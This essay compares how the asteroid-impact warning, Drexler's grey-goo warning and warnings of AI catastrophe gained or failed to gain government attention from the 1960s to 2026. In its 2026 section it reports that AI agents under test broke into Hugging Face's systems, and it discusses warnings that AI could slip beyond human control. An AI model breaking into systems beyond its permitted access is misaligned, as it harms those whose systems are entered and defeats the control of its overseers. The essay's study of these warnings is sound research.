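In 1989 a small asteroid passed the Earth, and a NASA press release implied that it would have hit if it had arrived six hours earlier. This was wrong, because the asteroid's orbit doesn't quite cross the Earth's, but the story made headlines around the world. In the same year Chapman and Morrison published a popular book that described the Snowmass meeting, and Morrison briefed about 25 congressional staff. The professional society of American aerospace engineers then lobbied for a better search. In 1990 Terry Dawson, who worked for the chairman of the House science committee, George Brown, added a passage to a NASA bill requiring the agency to study how to find and stop dangerous asteroids.

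Morrison chaired the study on finding threatening asteroids, known as the Spaceguard Survey after a system in a science fiction novel by Arthur C. Clarke. Its report, published in early 1992, proposed six telescopes that would find 90 per cent of those more than 1 kilometre wide within 25 years. The telescopes would cost $50 million to build and $10 million a year to run, or about $300 million over the 25 years.

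The study on stopping asteroids led to a workshop at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, also in 1992. Participants included Edward Teller, a leading advocate of the "Star Wars" missile defence programme, and his colleague Lowell Wood. Many researchers arrived with plans to use anti-missile technology against very small asteroids, because a paper by Wood and others had described these as a great danger. According to Chapman, the paper was wrong and such objects burn up harmlessly in the atmosphere. Others proposed using antimatter. Teller wanted to practise by deflecting a real asteroid with a bomb. Chapman asked the organisers to leave his name off the report.

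The organisers had kept reporters out, which made the reporters more suspicious. A Wall Street Journal headline read, "Never mind the peace dividend, the killer asteroids are coming!" Critics suspected that weapons designers needed a new enemy after the Cold War, and that astronomers wanted money for telescopes. Other commentators just found the subject funny. Chapman thinks this giggle factor was inevitable with a hazard so hard to relate to. Columnists made fun of Vice President Dan Quayle when he expressed concern about asteroids in a speech, but they made fun of him constantly, so this is weak evidence of how they saw asteroids.

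NASA distanced itself from the two reports, printing few copies and issuing no press releases, and cut the money for new searches from a reported $1.5 million to less than $500,000. Chapman attributes this at least partly to the giggle factor and the controversy over Teller. He also mentions that Wesley Huntress, who ran NASA's planetary science, thought the search would compete with the basic research he preferred. That concern would have been reason enough to cut the funding, even if Huntress didn't find the subject laughable.

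*Science* refused to send a paper by Chapman and Morrison out for review, for reasons the two men never found satisfactory, but *Nature* published it in early 1994. Leading journals reject many papers without review, so one refusal is weak evidence of prejudice.

The public seems to have ridiculed the idea of an asteroid impact less than commentators did. When the psychologist Paul Slovic polled Americans in the early 1990s, only a quarter had heard of the hazard. Respondents were fairly respectful of what scientists said about it but wary of plans to act on it, especially military ones. In 1989 a Chinese news agency mistranslated an American report, and the evening news in China announced that an asteroid was about to hit the country. According to American press accounts, the broadcast caused panic in some places. Viewers who panicked clearly did not find the idea too silly to believe when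 it came from a normally reliable source.

### From Jupiter to asteroid 2024 YR4

In July 1994 fragments of Comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 crashed into Jupiter and left black spots as large as the Earth, which amateurs could see through small telescopes. Chapman thinks this turned the impact hazard from a theoretical curiosity into a real possibility in people's minds. Before the last fragments had hit, Congress asked NASA for a plan to find the most dangerous asteroids.

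The excitement faded quickly. Shoemaker, again overworked, took nearly a year to deliver the plan, which would cost about $60 million over ten years. By then the Republicans controlled Congress and Dawson had left. NASA recommended against starting because of its tight budget, and Congress held no hearings. So a spectacular demonstration got people's attention and probably changed their beliefs, but did not by itself get the survey funded.

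On 11 March 1998 astronomers announced that a mile-wide asteroid had a small chance of hitting the Earth in 2028. They withdrew the warning the next day. Congress held hearings in May, shortly before the release of *Deep Impact*, a film about a comet. *Armageddon*, which Chapman found preposterous in almost every respect, followed in July. NASA also opened an office for near-Earth objects in July and promised to roughly double its spending on the search. NASA managers had begun to take more interest in 1997 and had arranged a meeting on improving the search before the false alarm, so the alarm and the films do not deserve all the credit.

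NASA aimed to find 90 per cent of the near-Earth asteroids more than 1 kilometre wide within ten years. Halfway through, astronomers had found nearly 60 per cent of an estimated 1,100, according to *Defending the Earth Against Asteroids* (Morrison, 2005). Some delegates at the 2003 meeting in Frascati still complained that people giggled at the subject, but the idea of an asteroid threat sounded much less odd by 2011, when NASA announced that it had passed the target.

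On 15 February 2013 an object about 20 metres wide exploded without warning over Chelyabinsk in Russia, and flying glass injured many of the roughly 1,500 people who sought medical help. NASA's budget for finding and tracking such objects reached about $40 million in 2014, ten times the 2009 level. About half the increase came before the explosion, after President Obama had proposed sending astronauts to an asteroid. In September 2022 NASA deliberately crashed its DART spacecraft into Dimorphos, a harmless asteroid about 160 metres wide, and shortened its orbit around a larger one by about 33 minutes. Teller had wanted to run a similar test with a bomb thirty years earlier.

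In February 2025 the estimated chance that asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit the Earth in 2032 rose to about 3 per cent, then fell almost to zero within a week as astronomers refined its orbit. The 3 per cent was about thirty times the probability that had caused the embarrassment of 1998. This time, although people still made jokes, astronomers published each new estimate as a matter of routine, and international groups set up for the purpose began to discuss what to do.

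### What moved governments

Five things could have made the difference: physical evidence, a hazard scientists could count, a cheap first step, political sponsors and visible events. They did not all appear at once, so their timing gives some idea of what each contributed.

Physical evidence got scientists interested. Watson and his successors reasoned correctly about impacts, but few people listened until geologists could point to craters, dated rocks and an extinct species. In 1991 geologists identified the crater that the dinosaurs' asteroid had left in Mexico. A lack of evidence can't explain the delay that followed. Chapman says estimates of the number of nearby asteroids and comets were solid by 1990 and similar to those made decades earlier. NASA did not adopt its target until about eight years later.

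Scientists could also quantify the hazard. In *How a Near-Earth Object Impact Might Affect Society*, Chapman (2003) gave the delegates at Frascati the following estimates.

| Diameter above | Chance of an impact this century | Likely damage |
|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 40% | Trees and wooden buildings knocked down within 10 km |
| 100 m | 1% | Explosion larger than any nuclear test |
| 300 m | 0.2% | Destruction across an area the size of a small country, or a huge tsunami |
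| 1 km | 0.02% | Destruction of a whole region and perhaps a worldwide climate shock |
| 3 km | Less than 0.002% | Collapse of civilisation and death of most people |

These figures are less precise than they look. In 1998 Chapman had put the chance of an impact by an object more than 1 kilometre wide at 1 in 1,000 per century, five times the figure above. He also wrote that impacts kill hundreds of people a year when deaths from rare catastrophes are averaged over time. Morrison put each person's risk of death at around one in a million per year, or perhaps a half or a third of that, which comes to between 2,000 and 6,000 deaths a year in a world of 6 billion people.

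Officials could accept this uncertainty because asteroids can be counted individually. Morrison points out that the average number of deaths means little to most people, who want to know when and where the next impact will be. Astronomers can find each large asteroid, calculate its orbit and establish whether it will hit the Earth in the next century. A politician who pays for a survey can therefore report progress every year and will most likely have good news at the end.

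The price of this first step fell just before governments took it. The 1992 plan would have cost about $300 million and the 1995 plan about $60 million. The survey that went ahead cost NASA roughly $3 million a year, or about $30 million over ten years. The plans differed in speed and thoroughness, and the NASA figure leaves out voluntary work and most of the cost of the Air Force telescopes that found many of the asteroids. Still, it was a small sum for a government. Morrison writes that people did not see the survey as an obvious bargain when scientists first proposed it, but that it was a "no brainer" by the time of his article. The falling price and the decline in ridicule could both explain this change.

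Political sponsors turned interest in asteroid impacts into instructions to NASA. Without Brown and Dawson, NASA might not have studied the problem in 1990, and the subject was neglected after Dawson left. Military sponsors attracted much of the ridicule, but a military laboratory's search in New Mexico made more than half of the world's asteroid discoveries in mid-1998.

Felicity Mellor, who studies science communication, is much more critical of this alliance. In *Colliding Worlds* (2007) she argues that a small group of astronomers promoted the threat by telling it as a story in which technology saves the world. Such a story needs a weapon at the end, so the astronomers kept returning to the weapons designers despite their own worries about arms in space. Chapman's history supports part of this, since the survey took its name from a novel and the two groups met repeatedly after Los Alamos.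 But he and Morrison also argued with the weapons designers, and the astronomer Carl Sagan warned that a madman could use the technology to steer an asteroid towards the Earth. The asteroids are real, but Mellor's argument is still a good reason to ask who gains from a frightening story.

Visible events had the most effect when someone was ready to use them. The Jupiter impacts led to a plan that NASA declined to carry out, whereas the false alarm of 1998 came just as NASA was reconsidering its search. Visible events also seem to have done the most to stop people laughing at the risk, because people find it hard to laugh at something they have just watched happen.

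The giggle factor probably caused some delay in the early 1990s, when NASA was avoiding publicity. But it doesn't explain Shoemaker's overwork, Huntress's priorities or the change of power in Congress. If nobody had laughed, the survey might have started a few years earlier, though perhaps not before it became cheap.

### Grey goo

Drexler popularised the word "nanotechnology" in his book *Engines of Creation* (1986). A nanometre is a billionth of a metre, a few times the width of an atom. He imagined *assemblers*, tiny devices that would build things by positioning molecules precisely. Assemblers could make almost anything cheaply and cleanly, repair human cells and help people settle space. They would also be dangerous, because they could make more assemblers.

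If an assembler took 1,000 seconds to copy itself, and every copy did the same, the population would double 36 times in ten hours, to more than 68 billion. Drexler calculated that in less than two days the assemblers would outweigh the Earth, if they did not run out of materials first. Machines that could feed on plants and animals might turn all life into a mass of copies, which he called "grey goo". Nobody disputed the arithmetic, but critics questioned whether anyone could build the first assembler.

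The idea reached a much larger audience in April 2000, when Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, published the essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* in Wired. He warned that nanotechnology and other new technologies could wipe out humanity. Michael Crichton's 2002 novel *Prey*, in which a swarm of nanomachines escapes from a laboratory, had a first printing of more than 1.5 million copies. In 2003, newspapers reported that Prince Charles was worried about grey goo.

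### How scientists took over the word

Scientists do *boundary work* when they mark some claims and people as outside science. This protects the reputation of science and their own power to decide who counts as a scientist. In *Rage against Self-replicating Machines*, Granqvist and Laurila (2011) traced this process in American nanotechnology from 1986 to 2005. They interviewed 16 people and analysed congressional hearings, hundreds of news stories, articles in *Science* and the newsletters of the Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded.

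Nanotechnology gained a second definition in 1987, when Britain's National Physical Laboratory offered money for work in the field, which it defined as making and measuring things between 0.1 and 100 nanometres in size. Chemists could meet this definition without believing in assemblers, and many already worked at that scale. Drexler's followers complained that this definition distorted the original idea.

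During the 1990s scientists adopted the word "nanotechnology", along with some of the excitement that Drexler and science fiction writers had created, and founded journals and research centres. Their leading spokesman was Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University who shared a Nobel Prize in 1996 for discovering a form of carbon. Money was a strong incentive. A lobbyist told Granqvist and Laurila that the budget for medical research was set to double while funding for physics, chemistry and engineering stagnated, and that nanotechnology was a way to get Congress excited about these subjects. One physicist recalled colleagues "hyping way beyond Drexler" to win a national programme, which President Clinton announced in January 2000.

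Three months later, Joy's essay made the association with Drexler dangerous. Scientists had kept quiet about his wilder ideas while benefiting from the enthusiasm, but now they needed to separate themselves from him. Steven Block, a biophysicist at Stanford University, said researchers had to divorce themselves from "the lunatic fringe". The label applied to people as well as claims, so anyone who accepted it no longer needed to consider what those people said.

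Scientists also told the public about a more ordinary danger, that tiny particles might be poisonous. This was a real concern, and toxicologists could test it. In April 2003 Peterson and the futurist Ray Kurzweil testified at a congressional hearing on the effects of nanotechnology, and long-term dangers dominated the discussion. In December the national programme held a workshop on the same subject without any futurists, and its report focused on particles, education and social inequality.

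To be taken seriously, Drexler's group invented new names for their goal, such as "molecular manufacturing", and talked less about self-copying machines. These changes didn't win them government money. But the scientists' victory was incomplete, because they could not control novels and newspapers. Many people went on associating the word "nanotechnology" with tiny robots long after scientists had stopped discussing them.

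### Fat fingers and enzymes

Smalley set out his objections in Scientific American in September 2001. He argued that an assembler would need fingers to control each atom in a reaction. The fingers would themselves be made of atoms, so they would be too fat to fit in the space available. They would also be too sticky to let go of the atoms they held.

Drexler replied in an open letter in 2003. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduced this letter and the three that followed in Chemical & Engineering News, a magazine for chemists. Drexler said that he had never proposed such fingers. His devices would position whole reactive molecules so that they react, much as enzymes do in living cells.

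Smalley took the mention of enzymes literally. He answered that known enzymes work only in water, so a machine that relied on them could never make steel, silicon or most other materials of modern technology. He asked Drexler to describe any other chemistry he had in mind. Drexler explained that he meant a tiny factory with computers and conveyor belts, and no enzymes or roaming robots. He said that holding molecules in the right position would prevent most unwanted reactions. Smalley wrote back that pushing two molecules together usually produces the wrong reaction, and that "chemistry, like love, is more subtle than that". He thought a mechanical arm could make very few products reliably.

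Smalley argued more convincingly about how much remained unexplained. Drexler relied on calculations and his own 1992 book, and he could not point to a working device. But Smalley began by attacking a design Drexler had not proposed, and he ended by claiming that Drexler's failure to provide a working strategy amounted to admitting that assemblers could not work. That doesn't follow, because a device that engineers can't yet build may still be possible.

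Drexler also had less to prove than Smalley. He could show that the danger deserved study by making assemblers plausible, but Smalley could rule it out only by showing that they were impossible. Smalley came close to claiming this when he promised that there would never be a self-copying mechanical robot of the kind Drexler imagined. A US National Research Council committee that reviewed the question in 2006 was more cautious than either man. It concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict what such manufacturing systems would be able to do, and called for experiments.

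That middle position was hard to find in Chemical & Engineering News. Kaplan and Radin (2011), in *Bounding an emerging technology*, argue that both men used the magazine for boundary work, but that it also used them. They class it among *para-scientific media*, publications with close ties to scientific journals that also try to reach other readers. By presenting the dispute as a duel, such publications reduced a complicated set of uncertainties to two extreme views, which attracted readers and influenced research policy. Readers had to decide whether assemblers were possible, although it might have been more useful to ask what evidence would settle the matter.

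### Fiction, chemistry or money?

Scientists who rejected grey goo seem to have objected less to strangeness in general than to strange ideas that could harm them, because they did not avoid other claims that sounded like fiction. In 1999 Smalley told Congress that nanotechnology would begin a golden age and revolutionise people's lives. López (2004), in *Bridging the Gaps*, compares Drexler's book with a volume on improving human performance that Mihail Roco, a director of the national programme, helped to edit, and finds that both use techniques from science fiction to connect modest present achievements to a transformed future. Yet mainstream scientists used "science fiction" as an insult when they talked about Drexler.

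Chemistry was a serious objection, and it is the only one of the three that bears on whether the warning was true. But it doesn't explain the timing well. In 1990 a magazine published a technical critique by the journalist Garfinkel (1990), with an introduction saying that public discussion had contained no such critiques until then. That was four years after Drexler's book, and the few scientists who had heard of nanotechnology by then mostly considered it science fiction. They may have seen flaws in the chemistry without bothering to write about them, or they may have dismissed the idea before thinking about the chemistry. An outsider can't tell which, because neither reaction would have produced a published critique.

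Smalley's history also suggests that chemistry wasn't the whole reason. He read Drexler's book in 1991 and later credited it with starting his interest in nanotechnology. He spoke at Foresight conferences in 1995 and 1997. He published his best-known technical objections only in 2001, when there was a large national programme to defend.

The Foresight Institute claims that Smalley was trying to dismiss Joy's concerns because they threatened government funding. The Institute has an obvious interest in this explanation, but Smalley's own words partly confirm it. Drexler's open letter quotes him saying that a "fuzzy-minded nightmare dream" should not scare people away from nanotechnology, and that the national programme should go forward. However, Joy's essay can't have started the quarrel, since Smalley had already called Drexler's vision a fantasy in testimony to Congress in 1999. He was campaigning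 for the programme at the time, so he could still have had a financial motive, but it would have predated Joy's essay.

Drexler had his own interests, since he wanted the government to pay for a large engineering project to develop molecular manufacturing. He warned that neglecting it would amount to unilateral disarmament. A 2004 article in The New Atlantis, sympathetic to Drexler, claimed that politicians thought they were investing in his vision rather than in products like stain-resistant trousers. If so, strangeness helped nanotechnology get money, and scientists had a reason to keep the public excited about strange benefits while denying strange risks.

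Smalley may also have been sincerely worried about the effect on the public. He had recently read 30 of the best essays on nanotechnology by Houston schoolchildren. Nearly half assumed that self-copying robots were possible, and most of the writers were deeply worried about them. "You and people around you have scared our children," he told Drexler. The children hadn't found the idea too absurd to believe, and here too the people who laughed at it had professional reputations to protect.

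The three explanations fit different periods best. In the late 1980s there was no national programme to protect, so scientists' indifference was most likely due to the idea's strangeness and their unspoken doubts about the chemistry. After 1999, money best explains why they attacked the idea so publicly, though their arguments came from chemistry and the idea's resemblance to fiction made the attack easy to understand. These explanations don't settle whether Smalley was right about the chemistry, since he could have been correct even if he had funding to protect.

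### The warning its author withdrew

In *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* (2004), Drexler and Chris Phoenix argued that molecular manufacturing doesn't need robots that copy themselves. Drexler explained the reasoning to newspaper readers in *You have been 'grey gooed'* (2004). A desktop factory, fixed in place like a printer, would be simpler and more efficient than a swarm of self-copying robots, so engineers would have no reason to do the difficult work of building anything like a runaway replicator.

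This is a good argument that an accident is unlikely, because manufacturers would have no reason to build the dangerous machine. It is less reassuring about malice, since someone who wants a weapon may have a reason to build one. Drexler accepted that no law of physics rules out runaway replication, but he thought the main danger was what people would choose to do with powerful technology, and that talk of grey goo distracted them from it.

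Drexler seems to have moved away from small self-copying systems for technical reasons first, even if the need for respectability encouraged him to publicise the change. He said that researchers had begun to abandon such systems more than a decade before the paper, and his 1992 book already described factories. A cynic might still say that ridicule forced him to retreat, because the paper appeared only months after his institute announced that it would put more emphasis on the benefits of nanotechnology.

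Drexler regretted the name "grey goo" more than the warning. He still thought it would have been irresponsible to describe nanotechnology's benefits without its risks, but said a phrase like "deliberately engineered dangerous self-replication" would have attracted less attention. The name was short, funny and easy to picture, which made the danger famous but may also have made it harder for chemists to discuss seriously. A strange name can therefore draw attention to a risk while discouraging serious discussion of it.

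### What two cases can show

The asteroid warning had better evidence, but the table shows that the two cases also differed in many other ways, so we can't conclude that it succeeded because of the evidence.

| | Asteroids | Grey goo |
|---|---|---|
| Physical evidence | Craters, dated rocks, an extinction | Calculations and a comparison with living cells |
| Countable hazard | Yes, one asteroid at a time | No |
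| Cheap first step | A telescope survey | An independent review, which Drexler requested |
| Political sponsors | Members of Congress and the Air Force | Politicians interested mainly in the benefits |
| Visible events | Jupiter in 1994, Chelyabinsk in 2013 | None outside fiction |
| Effect on scientists' funding | More for asteroid searches, perhaps less for other astronomy | A threat to a new national programme |

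Any of these differences, or a combination, could explain the outcomes. If both ideas seemed about equally strange, strangeness can't explain why the outcomes differed, but nobody measured how strange each idea seemed at the time. Anyone who compares one success with one failure will also find some differences that didn't affect the outcome. Suppose a historian considers ten possible causes, each present in half of all warnings and none with any effect. On average, two or three will be present in the success and absent from the failure, and each will look like an explanation.

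Even the outcomes are hard to classify as acceptance or rejection. The asteroid warning was accepted, but it led to funding of about $3 million a year at first, and Congress's later target of finding 90 per cent of asteroids more than 140 metres wide by 2020 went unmet. The nanomachine warning was rejected but had some influence on policy, since Joy's essay and Crichton's novel were mentioned at a congressional hearing in 2003 as triggers for the debate over the risks of new technology. Whether a warning was accepted also doesn't prove whether it was right.

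Two cases can still refute sweeping claims. Governments eventually paid for an asteroid survey, so a warning can succeed despite ridicule. Publicity isn't always enough, since grey goo became famous without winning over chemists. Ordinary subjects can be neglected too: large volcanic eruptions sound normal but get little funding. To find out how much strangeness usually matters, we would need to know how often each of these things happens, and we can't learn that from examples people remember for their outcomes.

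Comparing responses to the same warning at different times is more informative, because much of the evidence stays the same. Estimates of the asteroid danger changed little between the Snowmass meeting and 1994, but responses to the warning changed a great deal. The estimates alone can't explain that change, although the discovery of the Mexican crater and the impacts on Jupiter may have made them easier to believe.

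The method suggested for testing Yudkowsky's claim about absurd predictions would also work for warnings. Researchers could list every hazard that witnesses raised before the House science committee in, say, the 1980s, and have separate groups of judges rate how odd each warning sounded and how good the evidence was at the time. They could then check whether odd warnings took longer to get funding than ordinary ones with equally good evidence and equally cheap remedies. Asteroids would appear on such a list only from about 1990, because nobody had managed to get the Snowmass report to Congress.

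## How AI catastrophe became a subject for governments

Decades before Drexler wrote about grey goo, mathematicians warned that machines might take control, but for decades governments took no notice. By December 2026 the heads of two AI companies had told the United Nations Security Council that people could lose control of the technology. The United States and China had agreed to hold talks about its risks, and the British prime minister had promised to make control of AI the main goal of his country's year leading the G20, a group of large economies. This attention had led to very little legislation.

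### From a codebreaker's essay to overpopulation on Mars

I. J. Good, a British statistician, worked on codebreaking during the Second World War with Alan Turing, who expected machines to take control one day. In 1965 Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. Each machine could then design a better one, until machines far surpassed people. People's future would depend on whether they could still control the machines. Good found it odd that hardly anybody outside science fiction discussed this. He thought the first such machine would probably be built before 2000. It wasn't, and for decades governments could ignore his argument without suffering any harm.

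In the early 2000s the discussion took place mostly online. Yudkowsky ran a mailing list called SL4, short for "shock level 4", after a scale he had devised in 1999. The scale ranked ideas about the future by how much they would shock a newcomer, from present-day technology at level 0 to runaway machine intelligence at level 4. He advised against explaining an idea more than one level above what the listener already accepted. This was an early attempt to measure strangeness, though he relied on his own impressions. Because the list was for people who already accepted level 4 ideas, members could develop arguments without defending the subject each time, but the sceptics who might have found mistakes stayed away. The arguments became more detailed in these years, but the evidence hardly changed because no AI system of the time looked dangerous. The people making the arguments also had little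 standing with officials.

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) warned about AI far more capable than any human. Many of its arguments had already circulated on the forums, but now an Oxford professor was making them in a book from a university press, and the physicist Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk were issuing similar warnings. The evidence had begun to change too. In *Facing AI extinction*, Krueger (2023) recalls that he did not expect human-level AI in his lifetime before deep learning, the training of large neural networks, took off in 2012.

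In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a new non-profit, published an open letter that thousands of people signed, including many leading AI researchers. The letter hardly mentioned danger, so it did not sound strange. It recommended research to make AI "robust and beneficial" and to avoid "potential pitfalls", a phrase that could cover anything from a biased loan decision to human extinction. Researchers could sign it without risking their reputations, and officials who read it might not learn that anyone feared extinction.

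Two months later Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese company Baidu, said that he did not work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not worry about overpopulation on Mars. His literal point was that the problem was far in the future. But the comparison also invites people to laugh, because a crowded Mars is funny in a way that other distant problems, such as a pension fund running out of money in 2090, are not. Stuart Russell answered that a better comparison would be a plan to move humanity to Mars without considering what people would breathe. His version is just as odd as Ng's, so their real disagreement was about whether safety work had to start early.

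US officials seem to have agreed with Ng. President Obama's White House concluded in a 2016 report that long-term concerns about superintelligent machines should have little effect on current policy. So the government had considered the danger but thought it too distant to be a priority.

Among researchers, ridicule may have mattered more. Krueger told Canadian parliamentarians that extinction was taboo for most of his time in the field, that researchers feared for their careers if they raised it, and that this delayed the public debate by years. He campaigns to halt the AI race, so he has a reason to blame a taboo rather than weak arguments. But he also remembers entering the field hoping that experts would have good reasons not to worry and finding that nobody was really thinking about it, which sounds more like they had neglected the question than considered and dismissed it.

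### Laughter at the White House

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The following March the Future of Life Institute published another letter, in which more than 1,000 people called for a six-month pause in developing the largest AI models. Yudkowsky wrote that this was not enough.

At a White House briefing at the end of that month, the Fox News reporter Peter Doocy quoted an expert's prediction that, without an indefinite pause, "literally everyone on Earth will die". According to Mediaite's *Fox's Peter Doocy Cracks Up Briefing Room*, the room laughed, and so did the press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre. People had been using ChatGPT for four months, but their experience of a capable AI had not yet made extinction a normal subject for a press conference.

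On 30 May, two months after the briefing's official date, the Center for AI Safety published its statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Jean-Pierre did not laugh when a reporter asked her about it. She replied that AI was one of the most powerful technologies of the time and that the country had to mitigate its risks before it could seize the opportunities, but she did not say she thought the danger was real.

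This is close to a test of presentation, since the same official was responding to the same alleged danger, but other things had also changed in those two months. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of deep learning, had left Google to speak freely about the risks. President Biden and Vice President Harris had met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and Sam Altman of OpenAI had asked the Senate for regulation. The statement can't have caused these events, because they all came before it. But they concerned AI in general, whereas the statement brought the word "extinction" to governments' attention.

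### How the 2023 statement lowered strangeness

Krueger says that he initiated the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*. Its organisers evidently saw embarrassment as part of the problem, since the introduction acknowledges that people can find it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks and gives overcoming this difficulty as one of the statement's aims.

The statement is a single sentence of 22 words with no scenario, so a listener has no swarm of robots to picture and no particular step to find ridiculous. Leaving out the scenario also makes the claim more likely to be true. Suppose that AI could cause extinction in five mutually exclusive ways, each with a 2 per cent chance. A warning about one would have a 2 per cent chance of being right, and a warning that covered all five would have a 10 per cent chance. Researchers who disagreed about the mechanism could all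 sign the general version. But the statement did not address a complaint on Krueger's 2019 list, that nobody can say concretely how the catastrophe would happen. Roose (2023) noticed in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* that researchers sometimes stopped short of explaining this.

The organisers also left out remedies. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, told Roose that a long list of proposals would have diluted the message.

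The comparisons with pandemics and nuclear war placed AI among dangers that governments already handled through treaties, budgets and ministries. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) extended these comparisons. It quoted the physicist Robert Oppenheimer on the atomic bomb, and Hendrycks recalled that the public had not been thinking about pandemics before Covid-19. The comparisons also had a drawback, since many Americans who disagreed with the statement thought AI was nowhere near as bad as nuclear war.

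Most of the press release's list of signatories describes their credentials. They included Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, as well as people who wrote standard textbooks, a former president of Estonia, and professors who study pandemics, climate change and nuclear technology. The organisers first showed the statement to a few eminent researchers, including Hinton, and it then reached the companies, where some employees signed. On Hollander's theory this order made sense, because the most eminent people had the most credit to draw on.

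The signatures, more than 350 at first, also let people see who else was worried. One aim given in the introduction was to create *common knowledge*, which exists when everyone knows something, knows that the others know it, and so on. A researcher who privately worries about extinction may keep quiet because she thinks she is alone. Hendrycks said that even people in AI wrongly believed there were only "a handful of doomers", and he described the statement as a "coming-out" for some industry leaders.

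The absence of a specific request may have brought the statement more signatures than its less strange wording did. The pause letter of March, which had attracted few signatures from the leading companies, did contain stranger language, such as a reference to "ever more powerful digital minds". But it also included a request that those companies stop what they were doing for six months, whereas an executive could sign the statement without giving up any revenue.

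### Attention rises, then falls

Official attention grew quickly after May 2023. That year the UN Security Council held its first meeting on the risks of AI, where China said the technology should not become a "runaway horse". In October President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. In November Britain held a summit at Bletchley Park, where Good and Turing had worked. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable AI models could do serious and even catastrophic harm. Britain and the United States each set up an institute to test such models. The countries at the summit also commissioned a scientific report on AI safety, which 96 experts led by Bengio published in January 2025.

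That same month President Trump took office and revoked Biden's order. In February his vice president, J. D. Vance, told a summit in Paris that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety". AI systems were more capable than in 2023 and the scientists who had signed the statement were just as eminent, but a government that cared more about growth and competition with China had replaced one willing to regulate. The asteroid search suffered a similar setback in 1995, when its supporters lost their positions in Congress.

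### The letter, the briefing and the summit of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The following week, on 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They said this was needed because the companies might soon automate AI research, after which AI could advance too fast for people to understand or control. Good had made the same argument in 1965.

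*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, identifies three choices of wording that let so many people sign. The letter asked for preparations to slow down later rather than a slowdown now, used "pace" instead of "pause", "slowdown" or "shutdown", and did not spell out the full existential threat. The 2023 statement had named extinction but no remedy. The 2026 letter named a remedy but said only that people might lose control, so each document left out what its likely signatories would have found hardest to endorse.

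The signatories had also changed. No leaders from Meta signed the 2023 statement, and its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, was a prominent critic of the idea. The 2026 letter was signed by Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist of Meta's superintelligence laboratory. John Schulman, who had signed the first statement as a co-founder of OpenAI, also signed the letter and wrote that it helped to establish common knowledge. Most of the 2026 signatories were neither executives nor famous professors, so they had less protection if an employer disapproved. In the end they took little risk, because OpenAI and Anthropic both responded favourably.

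On 23 September Altman and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, briefed the Security Council. Amodei said that badly managed AI could endanger all of humanity, according to Reuters' *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks*. Mint's *AI at UNGA 2026* (2026) reports that Altman said "we could lose control of the future to AI" but also warned against "doomerism". He seems to have been separating his own warning from less respectable ones, much as nanotechnology researchers distanced themselves from Drexler, except that Altman presented the frightening claim as respectable.

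Amodei proposed that countries begin with narrow agreements they could all support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, according to Zee News' *'Too powerful, too intimidating'*. He also wanted shared standards for testing whether people could lose control of an AI, and a system for notifying other countries of serious incidents. A ban on biological weapons is a familiar idea, so starting there would fit Yudkowsky's advice about shock levels.

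Two days later the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for the two governments to tell each other about incidents. Trump had begun calling all AI "super intelligence" because he disliked the term "artificial intelligence". The Chinese text called the same talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue"; ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both names. Bostrom's outlandish term was now an official American name for any AI, including chatbots. It had stopped sounding strange in a diplomatic document, but it no longer referred only to machines that could overpower humanity.

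US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the US and Chinese governments expected to exchange methods of testing advanced models and of "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). When Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi said that AI must always remain under human control. The two sides promised more cooperation but announced no major breakthrough. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had tightened restrictions on remote access to advanced chips, which shows that officials could discuss a shared danger while still competing over AI.

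Britain issued a stronger warning. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a committee of MPs that the government's AI Security Institute believed, without being certain, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. He wanted G20 leaders to sign a "Manchester compact" on AI in November 2027, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

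### Which possible causes came first

Official attention rose twice, in 2023 and in 2026, so a cause that explains one rise need not explain the other.

| Possible cause | Before the rise of 2023? | Before the rise of 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropic money | Yes, by many years | Yes |
| Capable AI in everyday use | Yes, by a few months | Yes, and far more capable |
| Endorsement by eminent scientists | Partly: Hawking and Russell in 2014, Hinton in May 2023 | Yes |
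| Warnings from company heads | At about the same time | Yes |
| Serious break-ins by AI agents | No | Yes |

Capable AI explains the timing of the first rise well. Officials had access to the arguments and to several eminent scientists in 2015, but governments did not hold summits about extinction until after ChatGPT. The laughter of March 2023 suggests that capable AI was not enough, and that respected people had to connect a useful chatbot with a remote catastrophe. The two causes probably worked together, since Hinton's warning would have attracted less attention if nobody had used a chatbot, and he might not have given it at all.

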